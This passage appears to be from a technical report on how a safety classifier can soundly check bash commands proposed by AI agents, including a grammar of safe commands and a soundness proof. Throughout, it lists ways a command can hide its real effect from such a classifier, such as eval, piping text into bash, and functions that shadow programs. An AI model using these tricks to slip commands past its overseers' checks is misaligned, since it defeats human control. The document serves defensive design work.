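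Jeannerod and Treinen (2018), in *Mining Debian Maintainer Scripts*, give another example. Debian allows its scripts to use `local`, a command that makes a variable private to a function. Because `local` is an ordinary command, it can sit inside a conditional. In their script, a function reads a line of input, makes `x` local if the line is `yes`, and then sets `x` to 42. Outside the function, `x` starts as 1, so the script prints 1 if the user typed `yes` and 42 otherwise. Jeannerod and Treinen say that this makes it undecidable whether a variable is local. That is true of scripts in general, since the condition could be any program. In this script, the analyser can't tell whether `x` is local because it doesn't have the user's input.

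A missing fact is a different obstacle from undecidability. When a fact is missing, the script's text doesn't determine the answer, so no amount of computing power can find it. An undecidable question does have an answer determined by each script's text and input, but no single procedure can find it for every script. Chu suggests two replacements for his first line, either of which makes the array's type unpredictable: an interpreter for a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer), or a function that measures the network latency to Google. The Turing machine's program determines its result, though the computation may never end. The latency may take only a fraction of a second to measure, but it depends on the state of the network when the script runs.

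Régis-Gianas and Treinen describe a bug in a Debian script for removing the mail program sendmail. The script looked in a directory for items of size zero and passed them to `rm`. Its author had probably assumed that a directory can't have size zero, but on one user's machine, which used the btrfs file system, one did. `rm` refused to remove it, and the user couldn't uninstall the package. The command was a short pipeline with a clear parse tree, but predicting the failure required knowing that a directory on that disk had size zero.

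A classifier can sometimes obtain a missing fact, for instance by reading `./foo` or checking which options are on, though it can't know a network reply in advance. Extra facts don't remove undecidability, but an analyser can work around it by accepting a less exact answer or restricting the scripts it handles. Missing facts are probably the more common obstacle with commands that agents issue, since few of those commands involve a long computation whose outcome changes what a later line means.

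### What a parser can still do

Regis-Gianas, in *Parsing Posix [S]hell*, the announcement of a conference talk, makes the broadest claim, that "statically parsing a shell script is actually undecidable". Jeannerod and Treinen make the narrower and more accurate claim that parsing is undecidable "in case of unrestricted use of alias".

Undecidability is a statement about all scripts, and it doesn't make any particular script unparseable. The parsing results apply only when an analyser has to parse a later line before the earlier lines have run, and those earlier lines can change how bash parses. They don't apply to a single command in a known shell state. Given the command's text, the alias table, the options and the other settings that the parser consults, bash reaches one parse tree or one syntax error in a finite number of steps, because otherwise it couldn't run the command.

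Chu lists C++, Perl and Make (a tool for building software) as other languages in which parsing can depend on the result of a computation. Programmers have used all three for decades. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue that shell programs can and should be analyzed before they run, as programs in mainstream languages are.

The proofs also assume that the parser must give a definite answer for every script, as Q had to return "loop" or "error". If Q may also return "cannot tell", it can give that answer for the script built to defeat it and never be wrong. Morbig and OSH use this freedom in different ways.

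*Morbig* (Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen, 2018) describes the Morbig parser as covering "a well-defined and realistic subset" of POSIX shell. According to Debian's manual page, *MORBIG(1)*, the parser carries out `alias` and `unalias` commands itself when they are at the top level of a script, outside any conditional or loop. If it finds one inside such a construct, it stops with an error, so it would reject the script with `./foo`.

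However, Morbig's rule allows the script from the halting reduction, because its `alias` command is at the top level. Morbig can return a loop for the last line without analyzing `M`, and the tree is right if bash reaches that line. Whether bash reaches it remains undecidable, but Morbig doesn't need to determine that to build the tree. This is the sense in which the top-level restriction "restores decidability", as Jeannerod and colleagues write.

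The restriction works only if "top level" means that the command runs whenever bash reaches it. In `./foo && alias mystery="for"`, the `alias` command runs only if `./foo` succeeds, even though it is outside any `if`. The parser must also know about aliases defined elsewhere, such as in a sourced file or an `eval`.

The restriction ruled out none of the Debian scripts. Jeannerod and colleagues ran their parser on 31,521 POSIX shell scripts from November 2016, and it accepted 31,484 of them, or 99.88 per cent. The `alias` command occurred only twice, both times at the top level. The researchers point out that accepting a script doesn't prove that the syntax tree is correct. About 2,900 of the scripts source another file, and the `alias` count excludes aliases defined in those files. Package scripts also follow Debian's written policy, which agents' commands don't.

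Chu's OSH solves the subscript problem by requiring quotes around a string used as an array key, as in `array['name']`, and treating an unquoted `name` as a variable. The parser can then build the same tree whatever type the array turns out to have. Chu accepts that this makes OSH slightly incompatible with bash, but argues that anyone can convert a valid bash program by adding quotes, without losing functionality.

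Under the original 2016 proposal, OSH would have interpreted one form differently from bash without warning. For an associative array `A`, bash uses the letter `v` as the key in `A[v]=x`, whereas OSH would have used the value of the variable `v`. By the time of a 2019 mailing-list exchange, OSH stopped with an error instead. In *Expansions in associative array subscripts*, Chu (2019) recommended testing scripts by running them under OSH, because it reports an error in the cases that are hard to parse, and a script that works there should also work under bash.

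OSH limits what aliases can do. According to *Known Differences Between OSH and Other Shells*, a page of the OSH documentation, OSH expands aliases only in text it has already parsed as a simple command. An alias for `{`, which opens a group of commands, therefore doesn't work. The `mystery` line should be a syntax error in OSH whether `./foo` succeeds or fails, because the `do` is out of place before any alias is expanded. Likewise, OSH accepts the command that turns on `extglob`, but the option has no effect on its parser.

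The same document shows that OSH sometimes parses code differently from bash instead of rejecting it. Bash treats `a[1 + 2 * 3]=value` as an assignment to an array element. OSH doesn't allow spaces there, so it splits the text at the spaces and tries to run a command called `a[1`. This does little harm when OSH is the shell, because the same program parses the line and runs it. But a classifier that used OSH's parser to judge commands meant for bash would get the wrong parse tree and no error.

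## What can stay unknown after the parse tree is fixed?

A classifier that has the exact parse tree bash will build for a command may still not know which code will run. A word in the tree can hold text that bash will parse later, name a file of other commands, or be a name whose meaning depends on the shell state. The classifier often needs only one more fact to identify the code, and sometimes that fact is already in the text of the command.

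### Text that `eval` parses

A variable's value normally can't add an operator to the command that contains it, but the `eval` command removes this protection. According to *eval(1p)*, a page of the POSIX Programmer's Manual, `eval` joins its arguments with spaces, and the shell then reads and executes the result. Take a variable from an earlier example:

```
x='one; date'
echo $x
eval "echo $x"
```

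The second line prints `one; date`. The third prints `one` and then today's date, because bash parses `echo one; date` as new code containing two commands.

The tree for the third line contains one simple command, `eval`, whose only argument is the literal text `echo` and a space, followed by the variable `x`. The two commands that bash will run are not in the tree. If the value of `x` is known, the classifier can build the missing tree by expanding the argument and parsing the result with the aliases and options that will be in effect at that point.

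A change of quotation marks makes the value of `x` unnecessary:

```
eval 'echo "$x"'
```

In `eval 'echo "$x"'`, the single quotes stop bash from expanding `$x` before `eval` runs, so `eval` parses `echo "$x"` whatever `x` holds. The classifier can parse the same text and find a single `echo`. The value of `x` would become code only if bash expanded it before `eval` parsed the text.

`eval` joins its arguments before parsing them, so the classifier has to do the same. In `eval echo 'one;' date`, none of the three arguments contains two commands, but together they form `echo one; date`.

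Bash also parses stored text in a few other places. The command `trap 'echo "$x"' EXIT` stores a string that bash parses and runs when the shell exits. Greenberg and Blatt model traps as a table that maps signals to strings, which the shell parses only when it handles the signal. A classifier can parse a constant string like `echo "$x"` in advance, but the value of `x` may change before the trap runs. In an interactive shell, even an assignment can cause a command to run later. According to Arch Linux's current copy of the bash manual page, *BASH(1)*, bash executes the contents of `PROMPT_COMMAND` before each prompt as if someone had typed them. The tree for `PROMPT_COMMAND=date` contains no command word, yet `date` then runs before every prompt.

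Arithmetic involves a related kind of second reading. When a variable's name appears inside `$((...))`, bash evaluates the variable's value as an expression:

```
n='y=5'
echo $((n))
```

This prints `5` and also sets `y` to 5, although the tree mentions only `n`. An unknown value can do more than assign numbers, because bash also expands any array subscript inside the expression. A sound analysis therefore can't treat `$((n))` as a plain number unless it knows enough about `n`, for example that it contains only digits.

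### Files that `source` runs

The command `source` is another name for `.`, which runs a file in the current shell. Suppose the file `colours.sh` contains the line `colour=blue`:

```
. ./colours.sh
echo "$colour"
```

This prints `blue`. The tree for the first line has a command word and one argument, the file's path. It contains nothing from the file itself.

The parse tree may not show which file the `.` command will open. If the filename has no slash, bash first searches the directories in `PATH`, as the manual text in *source* explains. The file it finds there doesn't have to be executable. Outside POSIX mode, bash looks in the current directory only if that search fails, so `. colours.sh` can run a file from a `PATH` directory even when the current directory also contains a `colours.sh`. Turning off the `sourcepath` option stops the `PATH` search, and newer versions of bash have a `-p`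 option that supplies a different list of directories, according to GNU. If the name has a slash, as in `./colours.sh`, the classifier needs only the current directory to identify the path.

Knowing the path, the classifier can read the file, but the contents may change between the check and the moment bash opens it. The proposed command may itself change them:

```
echo 'colour=green' > colours.sh
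. ./colours.sh
```

If the classifier reads `colours.sh` before it approves these lines, it sees `blue`, but bash will source `green`. These lines at least show that the file will change. An editor, a background job or a second agent working in the same folder could also rewrite the file without any sign in the command. The classifier needs the contents as they will be when bash opens the file. Reading them in advance is enough only if something prevents other changes in between, for instance because no other process has permission to write there.

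The effects of both `./build.sh` and `source build.sh` depend on what the script contains. But a sourced file can also change the current shell's variables, functions and aliases. If the classifier can't read a sourced file, it can't determine the effects of that line or the shell's state afterward, and it may not be able to determine how bash will parse the next line.

`eval` and `source` behave similarly because the shell uses the same procedure for both. In Smoosh, Greenberg and Blatt's working model of the POSIX shell, the main shell, `source` and `eval` all use a single loop that reads and executes each command before reading the next. Smoosh represents this loop as a node in its syntax tree. The node records where the text comes from, the line number, the state of the parser, whether the shell is interactive and whether the loop is at the top level. These nodes can be nested, as when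 a script sources a file that calls `eval`, so the timing rules for aliases apply again at each level.

Smoosh follows the POSIX standard, so it describes bash only approximately. In Greenberg and Blatt's comparison, Smoosh passed all 418 POSIX tests used, while bash 4.4 failed four in POSIX mode and eight outside it. The two shells agree closely enough for a classifier to copy Smoosh's design. In that design, one routine takes text and a shell state, and handles the main command, the argument of `eval` and a sourced file in the same way. The routine is useful only where the classifier can obtain the text.

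### Commands inside `$(...)` and their output

Here is a common way to create a file with today's date in its name:

```
touch "notes-$(date +%F).txt"
```

The parse tree for `touch "notes-$(date +%F).txt"` contains a `touch` command whose one argument has three parts: the text `notes-`, a command substitution that holds a complete tree for `date +%F`, and the text `.txt`. The classifier can identify both commands from this tree, but not the output of `date`, which will become part of the file name.

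Checking the inner command needs no new technique, because it is an ordinary command. Its words may contain further substitutions:

```
echo "$(basename "$(pwd)")"
```

Bash runs `pwd` first, passes its output to `basename`, and passes the result to `echo`. If the current directory is `/home/ana/notes`, the line prints `notes`. The classifier reaches all three commands by recursively checking the command inside each substitution.

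It has to look in every place where bash expands words. Greenberg and Blatt list assignments, arguments, redirection targets, the items of a `for` loop, and both the subject and the patterns of a `case` statement. Blocks of text inside a script can contain substitutions too:

```
cat <<END
Today is $(date).
END
```

A here-document that begins with `cat <<END` passes the lines up to `END` to `cat` as input. If those lines contain `$(date)`, bash runs `date` while preparing the input. If the first line is `cat <<'END'`, with quotation marks, bash leaves the text unchanged and `cat` prints `$(date)` literally.

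The older notation for command substitution uses backquotes. A nested substitution needs backslashes before its backquotes, so a classifier has to remove a layer of backslashes before it parses the inner command. With `$(...)`, bash takes all the characters between the parentheses as the command.

The output is harder to predict. Suppose `list.txt` contains file names:

```
wc -l $(cat list.txt)
```

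Bash removes trailing newlines from the output and then treats the rest like the value of an unquoted variable. The file can therefore supply any number of arguments, and one of them might be an option for `wc`.

To know the arguments exactly, the classifier would need the contents of `list.txt` at the moment `cat` reads it, but it can often decide with less information. `date +%F` prints a date such as `2026-10-07`, which contains no slash, so the `touch` command can only affect files in the current directory whose names start with `notes-`. The classifier must know how `date` behaves to establish this, because the parse tree doesn't include a program's output. In the `wc` example, the classifier may not need to know the arguments if it can rely on `wc` only reading files and the policy permits `wc` to read any file.

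The output matters much more when it supplies the command word:

```
$(cat tool.txt) notes.txt
```

If `tool.txt` contains `wc -l`, bash expands `$(cat tool.txt) notes.txt` and runs `wc -l notes.txt`. Approving the inner command, `cat tool.txt`, as harmless doesn't establish whether the outer command is safe, because its program is still unknown.

The two forms of command substitution also affect the shell state differently. `$(...)` runs in a subshell, so `echo "$(cd docs; pwd)"` leaves the current directory unchanged. Bash 5.3 added a form whose side effects, Arch Linux notes, persist after the substitution ends, so `echo "${ cd docs; pwd; }"` prints the same path but leaves the shell in `docs`. For this form, the classifier has to apply the inner command's changes to its record of the shell state before it checks the next command.

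Process substitution avoids the problem of unknown arguments. In `diff <(sort a.txt) <(sort b.txt)`, bash runs the two `sort` commands and gives `diff` two file names to read their output from. The output is unknown, but it arrives as the contents of a file, so it can't become an option or a command name unless the program that reads it uses it that way.

### A command word from a variable

The tree for `$viewer notes.txt` is certain, but the program depends on the variable. With the usual separators in `IFS`, different values of `viewer` have these results:

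| Value of `viewer` | What bash does |
|---|---|
| `cat` | Runs `cat notes.txt` |
| `head -n 1` | Runs `head` with the arguments `-n`, `1` and `notes.txt` |
| Empty or unset | Looks for a command called `notes.txt` |
| `date; cat` | Looks for a command called `date;` |
| `colour=blue` | Looks for a command called `colour=blue` |
| `eval` | Parses `notes.txt` as new code |

The empty value has this effect because bash takes the first word left after expansion as the command name. When `$viewer` expands to nothing, the next word becomes the command name. Writing `"$viewer"` would keep an empty word there, and bash would report that it can't find the command. If `$viewer` held `head -n 1`, the quotation marks would make bash treat the whole value as the name of one program, which presumably doesn't exist.

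The values `date; cat` and `colour=blue` fail because bash identifies operators and assignments before it expands the variable. For the same reason, a value of `if` doesn't start a conditional, and a value that names an alias isn't expanded as one.

If the command word turns out to be `eval`, the line keeps its parse tree, but bash parses the arguments again as code. So when the command word is completely unknown, the classifier can't assume that the other words are only data.

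Even when the command word is known, the program it starts may not be. In `nice "$tool" notes.txt`, bash runs `nice`, which then starts whichever program `tool` names. The parse tree looks like that of any command with two arguments, so a classifier needs rules specific to `nice` to identify the first argument as the name of another program.

The variable's value is unknown in all these cases, but the classifier doesn't always need the exact value. If `viewer` can only be `cat` or `head`, the classifier can check both resulting commands and approve the line if both comply with the policy.

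### Functions and command lookup

Even a literal command word may not identify a program, because a function can have the same name:

```
wc() { echo "$# arguments"; }
wc -l notes.txt
```

The second line prints `2 arguments` and never opens `notes.txt`. Its parse tree would be the same without the function. To determine what the line does, the classifier must account for the functions defined in the shell when the line runs.

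GNU's *3.7.2 Command Search and Execution* gives the order in which bash looks up a name that contains no slash:

1. It looks for a function with that name.
2. It looks for a built-in command.
3. It checks a table of program paths that it has remembered from earlier searches.
4. It searches the directories in `PATH` for an executable file.
5. If the search fails, it runs a function called `command_not_found_handle`, if one exists. Otherwise it prints an error.

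Putting a backslash in front of a name, as in `\wc`, prevents alias expansion but doesn't bypass a function named `wc`, because bash removes the backslash before looking up the name. Because of the fifth step, even a misspelled command can run code.

The command paths that Bash remembers are another part of the shell state that doesn't appear in the text. Bash looks up a command name in a hash table of these paths and searches `PATH` only if the name isn't there. Scripts can write to this table through the `BASH_CMDS` array. After `BASH_CMDS[today]=/bin/date`, the command `today` prints the date, although no file in `PATH` has that name. A classifier that checked only `PATH` would predict an error.

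In POSIX mode, bash looks up the 16 names that the standard calls special built-ins before it looks for functions. According to GNU's *4.4 Special Builtins*, they include `eval`, `.`, `source`, `exec`, `export`, `set`, `trap` and `unset`. In default mode, bash looks for functions first, so a function called `eval` replaces the real `eval`. A function can replace ordinary built-ins, such as `cd` and `echo`, in either mode.

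Ramey confirmed in 2023 that bash has no special built-ins outside POSIX mode. If someone defines a function called `export` and then turns POSIX mode on, bash uses the built-in `export` while the mode is on. In POSIX mode, bash also refuses to define a function with the same name as any of the 16 special built-ins. Ramey defended the refusal by arguing that such a function would never run.

In default mode, writing a program's full path doesn't guarantee that bash will run that program, because bash lets a function's name contain slashes. One of the test files that GNU distributes with bash defines a function called `/bin/echo`, whose body prints `bad echo`, and then runs `/bin/echo foo`. According to GNU's notes on POSIX mode, the shell won't execute a function with a slash in its name in that mode, which implies that it will in default mode. Few people are likely to define such functions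 by accident, but a claim of soundness in default mode still depends on the assumption that there are none.

The proposed command may define a function itself, in which case the classifier can read its body. An earlier command in the same session, a startup file or a sourced file may also have defined the function. Bash can also receive a function through the environment, the list of names and values that a program receives when it starts. The reader comment *export -f* on the news site LWN.net (CChittleborough, 2014) shows that after `export -f hello`, a newly started bash can run the function `hello` too.

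A fresh shell for each command therefore gives weaker guarantees about functions than about aliases, because a new bash process can inherit functions from the environment but doesn't inherit aliases. The tool that starts the shell can prevent this by passing the option `-p`, which makes bash ignore functions in the environment and skip startup files. Even without `-p`, bash doesn't inherit functions with a slash in their names, since the test file that defines `/bin/echo` presents it as an example of a name that bash can't export.

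In a long-running session, `declare -F` lists the names of all functions, and `declare -f` prints their bodies too. As with aliases, the classifier needs the list from just before the proposed command runs. It also has to trust the output, because `declare` is an ordinary built-in and a function could have replaced it.

Having the body of a function doesn't make a call to it as simple as a call to a program. GNU's *3.3 Shell Functions* explains that a function runs in the current shell, so it can change the shell's variables and working directory. A redirection can also be part of the definition:

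```
greet() { echo hello; } > greeting.txt
greet
```

Bash opens `greeting.txt` when the second line calls the function. The call contains no redirection, and the definition on its own writes nothing.

If no function or built-in matches, bash looks for an executable file on disk. The name `wc` normally leads to the standard program, but the file may be a compiled program or a script, and its contents can't be determined from the command text. A classifier's prediction that `wc` counts lines therefore depends on nobody having replaced the file or put another `wc` in an earlier `PATH` directory.

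### Tracing a value to a constant

Many variables in short scripts get their values a line or two before the script uses them:

```
tool=wc
file=notes.txt
"$tool" -l "$file"
```

A classifier can work out that the last line runs `wc -l notes.txt` by going through the commands in the order bash would execute them and keeping a table of each variable's possible values. If an assignment contains only literal text or known variables, the classifier can calculate the new value. The classifier marks a variable as "unknown" if its value comes from `read` or from a program whose output the classifier can't predict.

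At a conditional, the classifier follows both branches and combines the results:

```
if test -f draft.txt; then
  file=draft.txt
else
  file=notes.txt
fi
wc -l "$file"
```

After the `fi`, `file` has two possible values, so the predicted effects include reading either file. This prediction is sound without any knowledge of the disk. The classifier can handle a loop such as `for tool in wc cat` the same way, with two possible values for `tool`. A loop that keeps adding characters to a variable may produce an unlimited number of values, so the classifier must describe them more loosely or mark the variable as unknown.

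The order of expansion can defeat a careless version of this method:

```
tool=cat
tool=wc $tool notes.txt
```

The second line runs `cat`. Bash expands the words of a simple command before it makes the assignments in front of them, so `$tool` still has its old value. The `wc` assignment only affects `cat`'s environment.

Subshells cause a similar error. After `tool=cat; (tool=wc)`, the variable is still `cat`. In `echo wc | read tool`, bash normally runs `read` in a subshell, so `tool` doesn't change in the main shell. With the `lastpipe` option on and job control inactive, bash may run the last command of a pipeline in the main shell, which would set `tool` to `wc` there.

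Even `tool=wc` doesn't always set `tool` to `wc`, because an earlier command may have given the variable an attribute that changes how assignment works. If `tool` has the integer attribute, bash evaluates `wc` as arithmetic and, unless there is a variable called `wc`, stores `0`. If `tool` is a name reference, the assignment changes some other variable. If it is read-only, the assignment fails. An analysis can assume that a variable has none of these attributes, but it must then include that assumption in the definition of *S*, the set of permitted starting states. The assumption is more reasonable for a fresh shell than for a session that has been open for hours.

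Function calls complicate tracing further. In an example from GNU, a script sets a global variable `var` and calls `func1`, which creates a local `var` with a different value and calls `func2`. `func2` then prints the local value of `var`, because bash looks for a variable in the calling functions before it uses the global one. If the main script called `func2` directly, `func2` would print the global value. A classifier therefore has to trace a function's body again for different callers, or combine the values that all of them could supply.

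Existing tools do only part of this. Greenberg and Blatt used Smoosh to build a stepper that shows each stage of expansion and execution in a simulated environment. The stepper can carry placeholders for unknown values, but it follows only one path through a script, doesn't record what files contain and can't run external programs. It is useful for explaining a script to a person, but a sound analysis also has to cover the branches it leaves out. Greenberg and Blatt also mention ABash, a static analysis from 2007 that tracks untrusted data through bash scripts, and note limitations in its parser and its model of expansion.

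The table shows which unknowns the classifier can resolve by tracing the relevant value to a constant in the same text. The tracing must account for scope, attributes and the order of expansion.

| Unknown | Does a constant in the text settle it? | What the classifier still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The text that `eval` parses | Yes | The aliases and parser options in effect at that point |
| The path that `source` opens | Yes, if it contains a slash | The current directory, if the path is relative |
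| The contents of a sourced file | No | The contents when bash opens the file |
| The output of `$(...)` | Only if the arguments determine it, as in `$(echo wc)` | Otherwise, the output or a reliable bound on it |
| A command word from a variable | Yes | The result of looking up that name |
| A value from `read`, the starting environment or the network | No | The value itself, or a bound on it |
| A function defined in the same text | Yes, if the definition is certain to run before the call | The variables that the function uses |
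| A function from the session, a startup file or the environment | No | The shell's list of functions, with their bodies |
| The program file that a name leads to | No | The remembered paths, `PATH` and the files on disk |

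## Which part of bash can a safety classifier analyse soundly?

A classifier can keep its predictions sound by analysing only the commands whose unknowns it can resolve or bound, and escalating the rest. Escalating a command means withholding automatic approval and passing the command to another check, to a person, or back to the agent. A classifier's analysable fragment is the set of commands it can analyse soundly.

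The fragment of bash that a classifier can analyse soundly depends on the language itself, on which assumptions about the shell and the machine are allowed, and on how much information the classifier has about individual programs. The fragment is easiest to build in steps, starting with commands that contain no expansions, because each addition requires its own assumptions.

### Literal words and four operators

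Here is a command from the first step:

```
ls src && grep -n 'def' app.py | head -n 5
```

Every word is literal once bash has removed the quotation marks, so the classifier knows each program's exact arguments in advance. Four operators may join the commands. `&&` runs the next command if the previous one succeeded, `||` runs it if the previous one failed, `;` runs it either way, and `|` sends the output of one command to the next.

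Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, uses this subset. According to the *Rules* page of the Codex documentation, the agent splits a script into separate commands only if the script is a linear chain of plain words joined by those four operators. It then compares each command with the user's rules and applies the strictest result, so a rule that allows `git add` does not approve `git add . && rm old.txt`. If the script contains a redirection, a substitution, a variable, a wildcard or control flow such as a loop, Codex treats the whole script as a single argument to `bash -lc`, and a rule about `git add` no longer matches.

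The Codex source code confirms the basic design. OpenAI's parsing function accepts only listed parts of a parse tree, such as commands, words, quoted strings and pipelines, and stops if it finds anything else or a syntax error. Listing what to accept is safer than listing what to reject, because any bash feature the developers forgot then falls outside the subset.

Since December 2025, the list has also included words that combine quoted and unquoted text, such as `-g"*.py"`. In February 2026 OpenAI added a separate function that extracts the words of a single command followed by a here-document. Those words identify the program, but the here-document may itself be a program in another language, and a classifier cannot determine its effects from them.

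When OpenAI brought the splitting into the current version of Codex in July 2025, the developers reasoned that two expressions that are each safe alone remain safe when one of the four operators joins them. The change let Codex approve `grep -R "Cargo.toml" -n || true`, for example. This reasoning works for most pairs of inspection commands, but not in general. Suppose the policy lets an agent read files only in the current project. `cd ..` reads nothing, and `cat notes.txt` reads a file in the project, but `cd ..; cat notes.txt` reads a file outside it. `echo date` only prints a word, and `bash` with no input does nothing, but `echo date | bash` runs `date`. The rule holds only if the prediction for the second command covers every state the first command can leave behind and any input it can send.

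Even for a single command made of literal words, a classifier's analysis is sound only under three assumptions. Bash must build the same parse tree as the classifier, the command word must run the program that the classifier identified, and the classifier's description of that program must cover everything the program can do with those arguments.

OpenAI handles the third assumption with a list of trusted programs, separate from the rules about syntax. OpenAI's *fix*, a code change from July 2025, added `true`, `false` and the line-numbering program `nl` to a list that already included `cat`, `grep` and `head`. The developers trusted `nl` because they found nothing concerning about it on GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse Unix programs. The absence of a known misuse is reasonable evidence, but a proof of soundness needs a complete account of what the program can do.

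A classifier usually needs to know a command's arguments as well as its name. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a draft based on a parser already in production, defines how to split a command into segments and extract their command names. The name is enough for a program like `cat`, which only reads files whatever its arguments are, but not for `sort`, which has an option for writing to a file.

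### Redirections to literal paths

The next step adds redirections such as this one:

```
tail -n 5 build.log > last.txt
```

The analysis now predicts a write to `last.txt`. It does so even if `tail` might fail, because bash opens the file before it runs `tail`. A redirection such as `2>&1`, which sends error messages to the same place as normal output, opens no file, so it adds nothing to the prediction.

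Although the path is literal, the file it leads to depends on what is on disk. `last.txt` may be a symbolic link, which sends the write to another path, or a hard link, which is a second name for a file in another folder. Another process could also put a link there after the classifier has checked. This step therefore assumes that the classifier knows the current directory and has checked the path for links, and that the path will not change before bash opens it.

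Some files also change what other programs do. Git, for example, reads settings from a folder called `.git`, and those settings can name other programs for Git to run. If a command may write to that folder, the classifier's description of `git` may no longer be correct afterwards. The simplest remedy is to exclude writes to such folders from the fragment.

### Variables and patterns in arguments

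The command word stays literal, but its arguments may now contain variables. In `wc -l "$file"`, the classifier substitutes the value of `file` if it has traced the variable to a constant. Otherwise it must predict that `wc` may read any file, which some policies permit. For `touch "$file"`, if `file` is untraced, it must predict that the command may create any file, and it will probably have to escalate.

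A program may also interpret an unknown value as an option. Many programs take `--` to mean that no options follow, so `wc -l -- "$file"` ensures that `wc` treats the value as a file name. Without `--`, the classifier's description of the program has to cover every option the value could select. If the variable is unquoted, the description also has to cover any number of extra arguments.

A classifier can partly predict what a file-name pattern will expand to. Every name that matches `*.txt` ends in `.txt` and lies in the current directory, though it may begin with a hyphen and look like an option. Writing `./*.txt` prevents this. If no file matches in `wc -l *.txt`, bash normally passes the pattern itself to `wc`, which does little harm. With the `nullglob` option on, however, bash deletes the pattern, and `wc` waits for input. The classifier needs the option's setting, or it must account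 for both outcomes.

Only expansions that look up a value belong in this step, so the fragment leaves out arithmetic and assigning forms such as `${x:=5}`.

### Commands inside `$(...)`

An argument may contain `$(...)` if the command inside the parentheses is itself in the fragment. Take this line:

```
wc -l "$(basename old/notes.txt)"
```

The analysis adds the effects of `basename old/notes.txt` to the prediction. If it can't calculate the command's output, it treats that output like an unknown variable. The inner command is always shorter than the outer one, so the analysis eventually reaches a command with no substitutions.

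The command substitution runs in a subshell, so the classifier has to carry forward only the substitution's changes to files. The fragment leaves out the form added in bash 5.3, which runs in the current shell.

Finding every command in the text is easier than predicting what each will do. safecmd, a tool that checks commands against an allowlist, looks inside pipelines, substitutions, subshells and here-documents. By default it approves `find . -name "*.py" | xargs cat`, in which `xargs` turns the output of `find` into arguments for `cat`. The file names don't appear in the text, but the approval is still sound if the policy lets `cat` read any file, because no argument makes `cat` write one. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a program with an option for writing files.

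### Loops and functions

According to runok's *Compound Commands*, the documentation of another command checker, runok extracts simple commands from `for` loops and `case` statements. Extraction finds the `wc` command in the following loop, but the classifier also needs the values of `f`:

```
for f in a.txt b.txt; do wc -l "$f"; done
```

Since the list is literal, the classifier can replace the loop with `wc -l a.txt; wc -l b.txt`. Bash expands the list once, before the first pass, so the body of the loop can't add items to it. The replacement is sound only if `f` has no attribute that changes how assignment works. If the list is a pattern such as `./*.txt`, the classifier can analyse the body once, treating `f` as any value that matches the pattern.

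Because a `while` loop has no list to write out, the classifier needs a description of the shell state that holds before the first pass and after every pass, for example that `n` contains only digits. It then predicts the effects of the body for every state that fits the description. It doesn't have to determine whether the loop ends, because repeating the same permitted effects adds no new ones. A policy that limited running time would need further analysis.

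Functions defined in the same text work by substitution too:

```
count() { wc -l "$1"; }
count notes.txt
```

The classifier replaces the call with the body and puts `notes.txt` in place of `$1`. This is correct only if the definition is certain to run before the call and nothing redefines `count` in between. The function also can't call itself, or the substitution would never finish. After the definition, the classifier has to treat `count` as a function and no longer as the name of a program.

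Put together, the steps give this grammar, in which curly brackets mean "zero or more of these" and a vertical bar without quotation marks separates alternatives:

```
list        = pipeline { ("&&" | "||" | ";") pipeline }
pipeline    = command { "|" command }
command     = simple | loop | conditional | definition
simple      = literal name { word } { redirection }
word        = any mix of literal text, $x, patterns and $(list)
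redirection = ("<" | ">" | ">>") literal path
loop        = for NAME in { literal word }; do list; done
conditional = if list; then list; else list; fi
definition  = NAME() { list; }
```

No command in this grammar can change aliases or parsing options, so if the whole text parses, the classifier can treat a line break between commands as a semicolon.

### What stays outside

The classifier has to exclude several commands even though they fit the grammar. `eval` and `source` run code that isn't in the tree, while alias definitions and commands such as `shopt -s extglob` can make the tree wrong for later lines. A classifier could admit `eval` with a constant string, but it would then have to check the string against the grammar too.

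The grammar excludes computed command names, such as `$viewer` in `$viewer notes.txt`, because the classifier can't interpret the arguments without the program's name. For example, `-o` makes `sort` write its output to a file, but makes `grep` print only the matching parts of each line.

Other built-in commands change how bash finds programs or when it runs code. `hash` can alter the remembered program paths, `enable` can switch a built-in off, and `trap` stores code to run later. An assignment to `PATH` also changes how bash finds programs, even though it has no command word. The classifier has to model these changes exactly or escalate, and for most of them escalating is the sensible choice.

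### Why the analysis is sound

The argument for soundness uses five assumptions, which together define *S*, the set of permitted starting states:

- Bash builds the same parse tree as the classifier.
- Every literal command name leads to the function, built-in or program file that the classifier expects.
- The description of each program covers everything it can do with the predicted arguments and input, given its environment and configuration files.
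- The starting variables, options and current directory are among those the classifier allows for.
- Nothing outside the command changes the relevant files while it runs.

The definition of soundness requires only that, from any permitted starting state, a command's effects are on the list. A proof for long commands must also show that, from any such state, the shell ends in one of the states the analysis predicts, because commands like `cd` touch no file but change what the next command does.

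The proof is by structural induction. It shows that the claim holds for the smallest commands and that each way of combining commands preserves it.

1. **A simple command without substitutions.** Every word expands to a value that the analysis has allowed for. The name leads to the expected program, and the description of that program covers its effects. The redirections open the predicted files. So the claim holds.
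2. **A simple command with substitutions.** Each inner command is smaller, so the claim already holds for it. The analysis adds the inner effects to the list and allows for any output. The rest of the argument is the same as without substitutions.
3. **`a; b`.** After `a`, the shell is in one of the predicted states. The analysis examined `b` from all of those states, so its effects are on the list too.
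4. **`a && b` and `a || b`.** Either both commands run, as with the semicolon, or only `a` runs, in which case there are fewer effects. The analysis keeps the final states of both cases. Conditionals work in the same way.
5. **`a | b`.** Both commands run at once, each normally with its own copy of the shell state. But they share the disk, so the analysis must also allow for any file that one command may change while the other is using it.
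6. **Loops and function calls.** Replacing a literal loop or a call gives a longer sequence of smaller commands, and the earlier steps cover those.

Every command in the grammar consists of a finite number of these pieces, so the claim holds for every command. To cover `while` loops, we would also have to show that each pass through the loop preserves the description of the state.

Consider how this works for a single line:

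```
cd docs && wc -l "$(basename old/notes.txt)" > count.txt
```

If `cd docs` succeeds and `CDPATH` (a variable that lists other places for `cd` to look) is unset, the current directory becomes `docs`. The inner `basename` only prints text. If the classifier doesn't work out that text, it predicts that `wc` may read any file. The redirection writes to `docs/count.txt`. With a semicolon in place of `&&`, the second command would run even if `docs` didn't exist, so the prediction would also have to include a write to `count.txt` in the original directory.

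### One false assumption

Suppose that an earlier program defined and exported a function before it started the agent's shell:

```
wc() { date > stamp.txt; command wc "$@"; }
export -f wc
```

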